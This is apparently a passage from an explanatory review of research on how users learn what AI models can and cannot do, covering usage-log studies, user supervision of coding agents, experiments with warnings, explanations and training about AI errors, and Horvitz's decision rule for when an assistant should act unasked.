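Companies that run AI assistants hold records of millions of conversations, with far more people than anyone could test in a laboratory. These records show what users typed and how the assistant replied, but not what users believed. If an office manager never asks for column totals, her records don't show whether she thinks the assistant is bad at arithmetic or she prefers to do the sums herself. Researchers have to infer people's mental models from their behaviour, often by comparing recent users with long-time users.

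### Six months with Claude

*Learning curves*, a March report by Anthropic (2026), compares new and experienced users of the company's assistant, Claude, using a sample of one million conversations from one week in February. It counts users as experienced if they had signed up at least six months earlier, and as new otherwise. Both groups could choose from the same models that week, so improvements to Claude over time can't explain the difference between them.

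Experienced users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. But these users also brought different tasks, so Anthropic estimated the gap again, controlling for more factors.

| What Anthropic held equal | Gap in success rate | What this removes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 5 points | – |
| The task | About 3 points | The effect of bringing tasks that succeed more often |
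| The task, model, purpose and country | About 4 points | Also the effects of picking a better model, of using Claude for work rather than personal matters or coursework, and of where people live |

To control for task, Anthropic sorted conversations into narrow groups, such as financial analysis of particular companies, and compared new and experienced users within each group. The gap shrank, so some of the original 5 points came from users' choice of tasks. It grew slightly when Anthropic added the remaining controls, which suggests that better models or easier purposes do not explain experienced users' success.

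Two people in the same narrow group can still differ a great deal, since one may be valuing a corner shop and the other a bank. Experienced users also wrote prompts that took more education to understand, by almost a year of schooling for each year since they signed up. None of the controls accounts for education.

The measure of success is also a problem, because Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded and could not see what happened afterwards. If a user thanks Claude for a plausible wrong answer, the conversation may well look like a success, and experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people often accept such answers. A user could therefore raise her success rate by learning to phrase requests well, without learning where Claude fails.

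Errors in these judgments are hard to find because, to protect privacy, nobody reads the conversations to check. Anthropic (2026), describing a pilot in which outside researchers studied Claude conversations, warns that the results depend on how researchers word their questions to Claude. Some questions that had worked well on a public collection of chats produced misleading categories when the researchers applied them to Claude's users.

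### Learning or selection

Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have learned to get more out of Claude, but acknowledges they may have been different from the start. The tasks with the longest-standing users included AI research and revising manuscripts, while those with the newest included writing haikus and checking sports scores. People who got poor results may also have left before six months, which would improve the average for those who stayed.

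An invented example shows how much departures alone could do. Suppose that Claude succeeds in 80% of conversations with half of all new users and in 60% with the other half, and that nobody ever gets better at using it. New users average 70%. After six months, 70% of the first half are still using Claude, but only 30% of the second half. The average among those who remain is

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%

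The gap is 4 points, as large as the one Anthropic found with all its controls, even though no learning has occurred.

Comparing each person's later use with their earlier use avoids this problem. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) made this comparison for 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, using conversations from April to September 2024. They left out anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months, so that most of the remaining users would be new. They divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last.

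People changed very little. Their sentences grew 6% to 10% longer, and the share of tasks they completed rose by no more than 2%. Differences between occasional and frequent users were about ten times as large as these changes. People who would become frequent users already wrote more complex messages and completed more tasks in their early conversations.

Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much as individuals did. Simple factual questions, for example, fell from 62% of tasks to 49%, while more complex research rose from 13% to 19%. Hicke and Tomlinson traced the change mainly to new users, who from the start behaved differently from people who had joined earlier, so these totals don't by themselves show that people were learning to use Copilot for harder work.

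New Copilot users brought more demanding work than earlier users did, while new Claude users brought more casual requests. Comparing old and new users can therefore overstate or understate how much people learn, depending on who is joining.

The Copilot results also have weaknesses. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each task was complete, and two people who checked a sample agreed with each other only 62% of the time. In a separate public set of chats, many of the conversations the model marked incomplete had no definite task, as when a user typed only "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion partly as a measure of how concrete a request was. If Claude's judgments have the same flaw, some of the gap in Anthropic's figures may arise only because experienced users state their requests more concretely. Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions among individual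 users.

The number of different purposes and subjects in Copilot users' conversations fell by roughly 10% to 30% between the first quarter and the last. The records would look the same whether users had learned what Copilot did well and kept to it, which would be good calibration, or had given up on tasks after one bad answer, which would be underreliance.

Exploring early may also affect who stays. In chat logs from 7,955 people, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* found that users settled into habits of phrasing within a handful of sessions, and that those who had varied their phrasing more at first went on using the chatbot for longer. A group of long-standing users will then contain more explorers than a group of new ones, even if nobody starts exploring more with time. (The logs can't show whether variety made people stay or whether keen users simply did both.)

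OpenAI has published figures on its agent Codex, but without comparing users by how long they had used it. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, estimated how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that people gave Codex. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who sent at least one task estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. A good deal of this rise may be due to improvements in the models and to growth in the number of weekly users, which increased more than fivefold between January and June, though some may reflect people discovering what an agent can do.

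The same data suggest that people can change how they work with AI within months when conditions favor it. At OpenAI, staff in departments such as legal and recruiting hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April, it produced about 20% of the text they got from Codex and ChatGPT combined, and within another month about 75%. The company was running training sessions and encouraging staff to use Codex during this period. These employees are far from typical, and using a tool more doesn't prove that they understand it.

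### Knowing the subject or knowing the tool

Experienced users may also succeed more often because they know more about the subjects they ask about. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides the best evidence on this. It covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 with Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands for the user.

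Claude used the transcript to rate each user's expertise at the task. It considered how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked it to verify, and whether the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner, while an accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce would count as an expert.

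The strictest measure of success, "verified success", required both Claude's judgment that the session had succeeded and firm evidence in the transcript, such as a passing test, saved code changes that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. Sessions that "hit trouble" contained similar evidence of a problem, such as an error or a failed test.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
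|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed and abandoned without any code after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions in the same month, on the same kind of work and subject, with tasks of similar value. Most of the benefit came from a working knowledge of the subject, and deep expertise added little more. Being a programmer mattered less, since in sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

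The office manager would probably count as an expert on her first day with an assistant. She knows what a duplicate claim looks like and which spellings to worry about, so she can say what she wants and recognise a bad result. Six months later her sessions might succeed no more often, but comparing her with less knowledgeable newcomers would make it look as if she had learned to use the tool.

Differences in domain expertise probably explain some of the gap between new and experienced users, but not all of it. If novices succeed 15% of the time and everyone else 30%, expertise alone would produce a 4-point gap only if the share of novices were about 27 percentage points higher among new users (0.27 × 15 = 4). That would be a large difference between groups doing the same narrow tasks, and the looser measure of success gives almost the same figure. The estimate is rough because the 4-point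 gap comes from chat, while the success rates by expertise come from programming.

Subject knowledge is also hard to separate from skill at using Claude in a transcript. People may learn to give precise directions and ask for checks by using Claude, which would then rate them as more expert in the subject. Users may also look more expert when a session goes well for other reasons. Anthropic did not control for tenure when it compared experts with novices, or for expertise when it compared long-time users with new ones. The 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people, so most users appear only once or twice, too few times to track their learning.

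### Approving fewer steps and interrupting more

Usage records also show how closely people supervise the work. In late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before acting unless the user had chosen to let it proceed without asking. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions.

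More experienced users interrupted Claude more often. A turn is the work Claude does after a user's message until it stops. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work, watch, and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, experienced users have learned something about when Claude needs watching, and their greater trust has not made them careless.

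The rise in automatic approval may partly reflect the default setting of the time, since everyone started with manual approval and some people may have taken a while to change it. Giving up manual approval may also mean giving up very little checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and suggests that approval can become a habit. (Anthropic was explaining why auto mode had since replaced manual review as the default on most of its plans, so later figures on automatic approval will say less about what users chose.)

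Experienced users' higher interruption rate may also have other explanations. Anthropic points out that they may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Their turns may also be longer. Suppose a new user's turns contain 5 actions each and an experienced user's contain 10. If the new user interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user 9%, the experienced user interrupts slightly less often per action, at 0.9 times per 100 actions compared with 1 for the new user.

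An interruption doesn't always mean that the user has caught a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in about a third. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Selection affects these figures too. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged at least about five a day. These heavy users may have been comfortable with automatic approval from their first week, while many people who disliked working this way had presumably stopped long before that point.

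Claude Code also stops to ask the user questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. Users need to know less about the error boundary when Claude raises difficulties itself, but it can raise only those it detects. An assistant that wrongly treats "Jon Smith" and "John Smith" as two people is unlikely to ask whether they are the same person. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

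Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude was improving during those months, so the staff may have had less to correct. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how well people supervise, unless we also know how many mistakes there were to catch.

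### Chat users who delegate less

Long-standing users of Claude's chat service were more likely than new users to work through a task with Claude in several rounds, and much less likely to hand it over in a single instruction. This seems to be the opposite of the pattern among programmers, since long-standing users of Claude Code handed over more, at least as measured by their use of automatic approval.

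Much of this conflict arises because Anthropic measured different things in chat and in Claude Code. In chat, it recorded whether people kept shaping the result, while in Claude Code it recorded whether they authorised each action, such as editing a file. A programmer can stop authorising each action and still decide what to build, reject the first version and ask for another. In the 400,000 sessions that Anthropic rated for expertise, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but about 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

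How much people delegate also depends on the product. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work, and a gap remained when the products ran on the same model. About two thirds of the difference was because people delegated more of the same tasks in Claude Code, and the rest was because they produced different things there. The typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but a single instruction in Claude Code.

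Programmers also have good reason to delegate more, since they can run the code to see whether it works. Coding has been moving from Claude's chat service to Claude Code, so some programmers who used to hand over whole tasks in chat may no longer appear in the chat figures. The long-standing users who remain may be those whose work needs more discussion. Following the same people across both products would show how much this shift affects the chat figures.

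The June report also includes a rare attempt to connect usage records with users' beliefs. Anthropic asked about 9,700 users how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own, then compared their answers with samples of their sessions. People who handed over more whole tasks thought AI could do more of their work. They may have formed this belief by delegating, or delegated because they already held it. Anthropic did not test whether AI could do the work, so the survey can't show which users had more accurate beliefs.

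### Failures that users notice

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, found that skilled users' conversations failed more often than other users', which is surprising if skilled users have better mental models. They used conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT's models. A language model rated each user's fluency, meaning skill in working with AI, from behaviour such as refining a request or questioning an answer. Other models looked for failures and classified them as visible, invisible or mixed. In an invisible failure, the conversation misses its goal but the user gives no sign of it.

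At least one failure occurred in 64% of conversations with the most fluent users and in 24% with the least fluent. But only 22% of the most fluent users' failures were wholly invisible, compared with 86% for the least fluent. Multiplying these shares gives about 14 wholly invisible failures per 100 conversations for the most fluent users and about 21 for the least fluent.

| Result | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
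|---|---|---|
| No failure found | 76 | 36 |
| Visible failure | 3 | 38 |
| Mixed failure | 1 | 12 |
| Invisible failure | 21 | 14 |

(The first column adds up to 101 because of rounding.) The fluent users' advantage here is smaller than it looks from the percentages. They had 14 wholly invisible failures per 100 conversations, compared with 21 for the other users. If mixed failures count as partly invisible, fluent users had slightly more conversations with a failure that was at least partly invisible (26 per 100, compared with about 21).

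Fluent users failed more often, partly because they attempted more complex tasks. Their tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent users. When Potts and Sudhof controlled for task complexity and conversation length, greater fluency was associated with more success.

Part of the link between fluency and visible failure probably also comes from how the models found failures, since questioning an answer both makes a user look fluent and makes a failure visible. Suppose the manager tells her assistant that it missed a duplicate, and it then produces a better list. Her complaint marks the conversation as a visible failure, even though she got what she needed. If a colleague accepts the first list without comment, a model reading his conversation may not spot the missed duplicate and would then count the conversation as a success.

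People can't learn from errors they never discover, so visible failures matter most for learning where an assistant fails. In 100 conversations, a highly fluent user reacts to about 50 failures, while one of the least fluent users reacts to three or four. The fluent user therefore has far more to learn from, which is another reason to doubt that time spent with an assistant is a good measure of what someone knows about it. However, Potts and Sudhof rated single conversations, so their results don't show whether people become more fluent with practice.

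The least fluent users may also have noticed more than they said. Their failures were especially likely to be what Potts and Sudhof call "the walkaway", in which the user stops replying before the problem is solved. Some presumably believed the last answer they got, but others may have seen that it was useless and closed the window.

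## Whether instruction and disclosure can replace experience

Telling people where an assistant fails could help those who don't notice its failures, but the information has to be specific. In the earlier example, the assistant botches 20 of the manager's 100 jobs, all of one kind. She gains 4 cents for each right answer she accepts and loses 16 for each wrong one, so she earns nothing if she accepts everything. A general notice that AI makes mistakes might lower her confidence to 70% on every job, which is too low to make accepting worthwhile. She would then do all the jobs herself and still earn nothing. If a warning identified the 20 jobs, she could do those herself and accept the other 80, earning 320 cents.

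Lower trust after a warning therefore doesn't prove that the warning helped. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback about an AI can fail to improve calibration. People may not change their stated belief, they may change it too little, or they may change it but rely on the AI as before. Many of the participants whom Jones and colleagues misled four times in a row changed their stated belief but not their reliance. Instruction can fail in the same ways, so it matters whether a study measured trust, behaviour or the ability to predict failures.

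### An assistant that explains what it can do

For *Transparent Conversational Agents*, Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues (2025) recruited 56 people to find recipes by talking to an agent, and analysed results from 52. Each person had three conversations with one of two versions. When the basic version didn't understand a request, it asked the person to repeat it. The other version told people what it had understood and what kind of request it expected. If someone added three ingredients one at a time, it also said they could name several at once.

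After each conversation, participants judged whether the agent had each of six capabilities. It had four of them. A correct belief scored 1, a wrong one −1, and "I do not know" 0.

| Average score (from −6 to 6) | Basic version | Version that explained itself |
|---|---|---|
| After one conversation | 2.65 | 2.38 |
| After two | 3.00 | 2.46 |
| After three | 3.69 | 3.73 |

Both groups learned, but the explanations made no clear difference. Someone who assumed the agent could do everything would score 4 − 2 = 2, so after one conversation neither group knew much more than such a person would.

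The explanations did lead people to speak in longer sentences, averaging 5.6 words instead of 4.8, perhaps because some people took the hint about naming several ingredients. The questionnaire didn't cover that hint, so it may have missed some of what they learned. The agent also explained itself only when a conversation was going badly or slowly, which gave it few chances to teach.

People learned best about capabilities they had come across. In 70% of these cases, they said they knew the agent had the capability. For capabilities it lacked, the most common answer was "I do not know" (36%). One participant asked the agent to read a recipe aloud and, when it didn't, blamed poor speech recognition and wouldn't rule the capability out. Ordinary use is a poor way to learn what a system can't do, so stating its limits plainly might be more useful than hinting at its capabilities.

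Developers can also change the assistant to suit its users. Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction*, found that conversations were more efficient and successful when an agent adapted its behaviour to what users already believed about it. Users then have less to learn, but developers have to know what users believe. Adapting also can't give an agent new abilities.

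### Warnings about known failures

A developer who has tested a system can tell users how it performs on particular kinds of cases. Cabrera, Perer and Hong tried this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). Their 225 participants spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and descriptions of the AI's weaknesses.

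The researchers fixed the AI's answers in advance. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but on only 3 of 10 cases from two difficult groups. With each of those 10 difficult cases, people in the last condition saw a note such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

On the review and bird tasks, people who saw these notes did better than people working alone. They did not do significantly better overall than people who saw the AI's answers without notes, but with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The notes helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people working alone, and adding the notes removed this harm.

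The fake reviews show that people can fail to use an accurate warning. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right on 20% of some kind of review, the opposite answer is right on 80%. Someone who accepted the 20 ordinary answers and reversed the other ten would get 19 + 7 = 26 of 30 right, or 87%, compared with 73% for accepting every answer. Participants who saw the notes scored below 73%, and the notes didn't clearly improve their judgment of the reviews they were attached to.

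These participants did seem to accept more of the AI's answers on ordinary reviews than people in the other groups. They may have assumed that an answer without a note was safe. That helped here because the notes covered nearly all the AI's failures, but an incomplete set of warnings could lead people to rely too much on answers without one.

The notes changed people's behaviour but had no significant effect on how much they said they trusted the AI, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the change. The notes also appeared beside the cases they concerned, so participants, unlike a chatbot user with a list of known weaknesses, never had to recognise a difficult case themselves.

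Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in the UK judge an AI's assessments of 15 pictures of skin lesions, some of them cancerous. Each participant first saw one of five introductions. The plainest had no examples, while the fullest included good and bad examples and a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the result a lot.

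Compared with the plainest introduction, the fullest one changed people's ratings of individual assessments. It also affected how closely those ratings matched the AI's performance, but only on some of the six performance measures tested. It had no clear effect on general trust in the system after the researchers accounted for how trusting people already were. Good or bad examples alone made little difference.

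Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each participant received one of five sets of pictures, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well participants calibrated their trust in individual assessments, compared with about 3% for the introduction.

This comparison exaggerates what people learned from the cases. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's performance on that person's set. Suppose everyone had rated the AI at 70% without looking at the pictures. People whose AI was 70% accurate would seem perfectly calibrated, and people whose AI was 50% accurate would be 20 points off. The set would then explain much of the variation in calibration even though nobody had noticed anything. In the actual study, the set explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings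 themselves, which is a better guide to what people noticed. Participants also never learned which assessments were right, so it is unsurprising that their calibration showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases.

### Showing how an answer was made

An interface can show where an answer came from and leave users to draw their own conclusions. Degachi and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and had them try four versions of a search assistant. The first gave only an answer, the second added its sources, the third added the search query it had used, and the fourth added a yes-or-no note on whether the answer matched the sources.

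Participants liked the sources and used them to check answers, and some copied the query into an ordinary search engine. But only three, who already knew a lot about such systems, inferred from the links that the assistant was searching the web. The extra information seems to have helped people check particular answers more than understand the system.

It may also have made them more critical. One participant found a link unrelated to the question about mushrooms and then wanted to check every source. Average satisfaction was 5.0 out of 7 with the plainest version and 4.6, 3.4 and 4.3 with the others. But everyone used the versions in the same order, so tiredness might explain the lower scores. Degachi and colleagues did not measure whether people caught more wrong answers.

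Explaining an AI's answer can improve people's decisions or only make them more confident. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people solving visual puzzles did better when they saw an AI's answer, but adding an explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. On questions from the US law school admission test, explanations from a language model gave the best results both for accepting right answers and for overriding wrong ones, possibly because readers can check a written argument against the question.

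### One training session and six months of driving

The best evidence that instruction can outdo experience comes from drivers. In *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020) formed two groups, one with strong mental models and one with weak ones, that later served as a comparison for new car owners. They first asked 231 people four questions about adaptive cruise control. People with at least three right answers qualified for the strong group, and those with at most one qualified for the weak group. Each group had 39 members in the final analysis.

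The researchers then widened the gap between the two groups by training them differently. The strong group saw diagrams and detailed explanations of what the system could and couldn't do, while the weak group saw only short instructions for operating it. Both groups practised in a simulator for 20 minutes with a researcher, who answered the strong group's questions in detail and the weak group's as briefly as possible.

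On 15 questions about the system's limits, the strong group then got 92% right and the weak group 47%. After six months with their cars, the owners Carney and colleagues followed got 66% right on the limits questions in the same assessment.

In the simulator, when the cruise control failed to detect a hazard, drivers in the weak group came closer to the hazard before switching the system off than drivers in the strong group did. Five of the weak group hit a slow motorcycle, compared with two in the strong group. Owners with six months' experience reacted more slowly to the motorcycle than the strong group did, but about as quickly when the vehicle ahead drifted to one side of the lane.

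A single session may therefore teach more about a system's limits than half a year of use, but the comparison is biased in favor of the training. The strong group knew more at the start, and 18 of its members had used adaptive cruise control before, compared with three in the weak group. The strong group also took the test minutes after the lesson. Drivers in Beggiato's study forgot limits they had read about but never encountered while driving, so the strong group might have done worse six months later.

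People were poor judges of how much they had learned. In the strong group, 95% said that they now knew more about the system's functions and limits, but so did 92% of the weak group, who had just got more than half of the questions about limits wrong. (Some of them may have learned from the simulated hazards, which came after the test.)

This is a reason to be cautious about courses judged by how confident people feel afterwards. *Agentic Education* (Naboulsi, 2026) describes a ten-module course in which Claude Code teaches people to use Claude Code. Twenty-seven software engineers rated themselves on ten skills before and after the course, and their average rating rose from 2.97 to 3.81 out of 5. Beginners gained 1.18 points and advanced users gained 0.46. The study had no control group or performance test, and the engineers knew that Naboulsi had designed the course.

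The course probably teaches people features they would otherwise miss. The largest gain was in understanding hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in Claude Code's work. Only one of the ten questions, about getting the agent back on track, dealt directly with the agent going wrong, and its gain was among the smaller ones (0.63 points).

When a learner starts, the course also checks the installed version of Claude Code and adds lessons on new features. This addresses only part of the problem that updates cause, because release notes list new features but rarely list the tasks that a new model does worse than the previous one.

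### Teaching the pattern of errors

Other researchers have tried to teach the error boundary directly. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), people made decisions on selected examples, saw similar cases, and tried to work out when a simulated AI went wrong. Only half of them described the pattern correctly, and those who did performed significantly better afterwards.

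Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, taught people written rules about when to rely on an AI. Their program looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little, and a language model writes a short description of each group. People then learn these rules with examples. The researchers tested the method on blurred street scenes, in which people had to spot traffic lights, and on multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5.

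| Share of correct answers | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, told each time whether to rely on it | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Training raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, a difference that was only just significant. People without training had also seen a card with facts about the AI, including its accuracy on different kinds of image. For example, the AI was right on 62% of images with one to four traffic lights and 90% of those with more than five. People who had only this card did no better than the AI alone, so the training seems to have helped in a way that the accuracy figures did not.

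Training had no effect on the multiple-choice questions. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, set out to explain why. They first asked whether language models' errors form patterns worth teaching, using two measures for any group of similar questions:

coverage = (wrong answers in the group) / (all wrong answers)

error ratio = (wrong answers in the group) / (right answers in the group)

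Suppose the office manager's assistant gets 15 of 30 lists of duplicates wrong and 5 of 70 other jobs. Lists of duplicates have a coverage of 75% (15 of the 20 failures) and an error ratio of 1 (15 failures to 15 successes), so a warning about them would be very useful. "Office work" would have a coverage of 100% but an error ratio of only 0.25 (20 failures to 80 successes), so a warning about it would be too broad to use.

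Stringham and colleagues counted a group of questions as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, or one wrong answer in three. They found such groups, including in the questions that Mozannar and colleagues had used. In a separate set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, five types of problem met the standard for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one type did, and it accounted for 11.2%. Someone who learned to expect errors on that type would still meet almost nine tenths of GPT-4o's errors on other problems. Sorting the problems differently might reveal other patterns, but lessons of this kind probably cover a smaller share of errors as models improve.

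Finding the patterns automatically was harder. The method Mozannar and colleagues had used didn't reliably recover the known patterns. GPT-4o came closer when given a list of a model's wrong answers and asked what they had in common.

The earlier study may also have measured the wrong thing. A person can correctly expect an AI model to fail at a problem and still answer incorrectly because she can't solve it either. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people to predict whether the model would succeed. Teaching improved these predictions, which is direct evidence that instruction can improve a mental model, but it did not improve the accuracy of people and AI together. A better mental model becomes useful when the person can get help elsewhere, such as from a calculator or a colleague.

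Training can also mislead people. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* warns that a trainer who fabricated the AI's answers could teach people to rely on the AI whenever the trainer wanted. A company that trains people to use its own assistant could have a similar effect without fabricating anything, because it chooses which examples they see.

### Hedges and refusals

GPT-3.5 often expressed doubt in its explanations, which Mozannar and colleagues suggest is another reason training didn't help with the multiple-choice questions. In one case, it replied that it couldn't answer because the question didn't specify which president. Participants could take such doubt as a cue to think harder, which would leave less for the training to add. The researchers did not test this idea separately, but it fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that readers were better at judging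 answers when a model's expressions of doubt matched its own confidence.

A hedge comes with the answer it concerns, so the user doesn't have to remember a rule or notice that a case fits it. But it has to fall on the right answers. Suppose that the manager's assistant hedges on 20 of her 100 jobs, and that she does those herself and accepts the rest:

- If 15 of the 20 hedged answers are wrong, she accepts 75 right answers and 5 wrong ones. She earns 75 × 4 − 5 × 16 = 220 cents.
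- If the hedges fall at random, about 4 of the 20 hedged answers are wrong. She accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and 64 × 4 − 16 × 16 = 0.

Random hedges leave a user no better off than accepting every answer. Hedging on every answer would have the same effect as a general notice that the assistant can make mistakes, and the user would probably stop reading the hedges eventually.

Users don't always welcome an admission of limits. Some participants in Degachi and colleagues' study were disappointed when an assistant referred them to an expert instead of answering, while others thought this was the safe thing to do. One said of the mushroom task that the assistant had done "a spectacular job in like not killing me" but had not completed the task. Degachi and colleagues hypothesize that such refusals lower satisfaction but raise trust, which still needs testing. If so, developers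 who judge assistants by user satisfaction may train them to admit too few of their limits.

### Which instruction shortens learning

Few of these studies measured more than one or two of the outcomes that matter.

| Intervention | Trust or confidence | Behaviour | Knowledge of what the system gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that explains itself (Reimann and colleagues) | Not measured | Longer sentences | No clear gain |
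| Notes on weak spots (Cabrera and colleagues) | No clear change | Fewer errors on one kind of bird, little use of warnings about reviews | Not tested separately |
| Demonstration of limits (Ventura and colleagues) | Changed for single cases, not overall | Not measured | Better on some measures only |
| Sources and search queries (Degachi and colleagues) | Satisfaction tended to fall | Some people checked more | Little gain without prior knowledge |
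| Driver training (Gaspar and colleagues) | Not compared | Switched off sooner near hazards | Much better, partly through selection |
| Lessons on error patterns (Mozannar and colleagues, Stringham and colleagues) | Not compared | Better results on one task of two | Better predictions |
| Coding course (Naboulsi) | Confidence rose | Not measured | Not measured |

People's knowledge improved most when interventions named particular kinds of failure and gave people time to study them. Naming a failure saves the user the slowest part of learning, which is finding out where to look. Suppose the manager's assistant misses duplicates in 80% of lists where a claimant's name has two spellings, and one list in 20 contains such a name. If she checks one list a day, she will wait 20 working days on average for the first one, and she may not see what caused the mistake. If someone tells her about the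 weakness, she can make up two lists that afternoon, each with a name spelled two ways. The chance that the assistant misses duplicates in at least one of them is 1 − 0.2² = 96%.

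## Who should start the help: the user or the assistant

Users can test what they learn about an assistant's weaknesses only if they think to use it. With explicit invocation, users have to ask for help, and they know what they want done but may have a poor idea of what the assistant can do. A proactive assistant offers help unasked. Its developers know which services they built into it, but the system has to infer whether the user wants one of them now.

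### When an assistant should act unasked

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, treats the assistant's side of the decision as a bet on what the user wants. Say the office manager opens an email proposing a meeting on Thursday. An assistant could open her calendar and draft the appointment, or it could leave her alone. From the text of the email, it estimates the probability *p* that she has the goal *G* of scheduling something. Each of the four possible outcomes has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for her. (*A* stands for acting and ¬ for "not", and the numbers are invented.)

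| | She wants to schedule (*G*) | She doesn't (¬*G*) |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant acts (*A*)** | *u*(*A*, *G*) = 1 | *u*(*A*, ¬*G*) = 0.7 |
| **The assistant waits (¬*A*)** | *u*(¬*A*, *G*) = 0.4 | *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*) = 1 |

The expected utility of acting is

*p* × *u*(*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*A*, ¬*G*)

and the expected utility of waiting is

*p* × *u*(¬*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*)

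The assistant should act when the first expression is larger. The threshold *p*∗ is the probability at which the two are equal. Let *B* be the gain from wanted help, *u*(*A*, *G*) − *u*(¬*A*, *G*), and let *L* be the loss from unwanted help, *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*) − *u*(*A*, ¬*G*). Setting the two expressions equal gives *pB* = (1 − *p*)*L*, so

*p*∗ = *L* / (*L* + *B*)

In the table, *B* is 0.6 and *L* is 0.3, which makes the threshold 0.3/0.9, or one third. If the manager is concentrating on other work, an unwanted calendar might leave her with a utility of 0.1 instead of 0.7. This raises *L* to 0.9 and the threshold to 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. Horvitz notes that a larger screen can lower the threshold, because an unwanted window covers less of her work. Being in a hurry lowers it too, because going without help is then worse for her.

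The rule for accepting Marvin's advice in the assembly-line game has the same form, with 16 cents as *L* and 4 cents as *B*.

An assistant that follows this rule perfectly can still be a nuisance. With a threshold of one third, it should act when *p* is 0.4, even though six in ten of those interventions are unwanted. The average gain is small, at 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the manager may remember the unwanted interventions better than the wanted ones.

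The probability *p* also covers only what she wants, and the help may be bad. If the assistant does the job properly 80% of the time, and a botched job leaves her 0.6 worse off, the gain from wanted help falls from 0.6 to 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. The threshold rises from 33% to 45%. To set the threshold correctly, developers have to know the error boundary as well as the user's wishes, and they know a language model's error boundary only roughly.

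### Asking first

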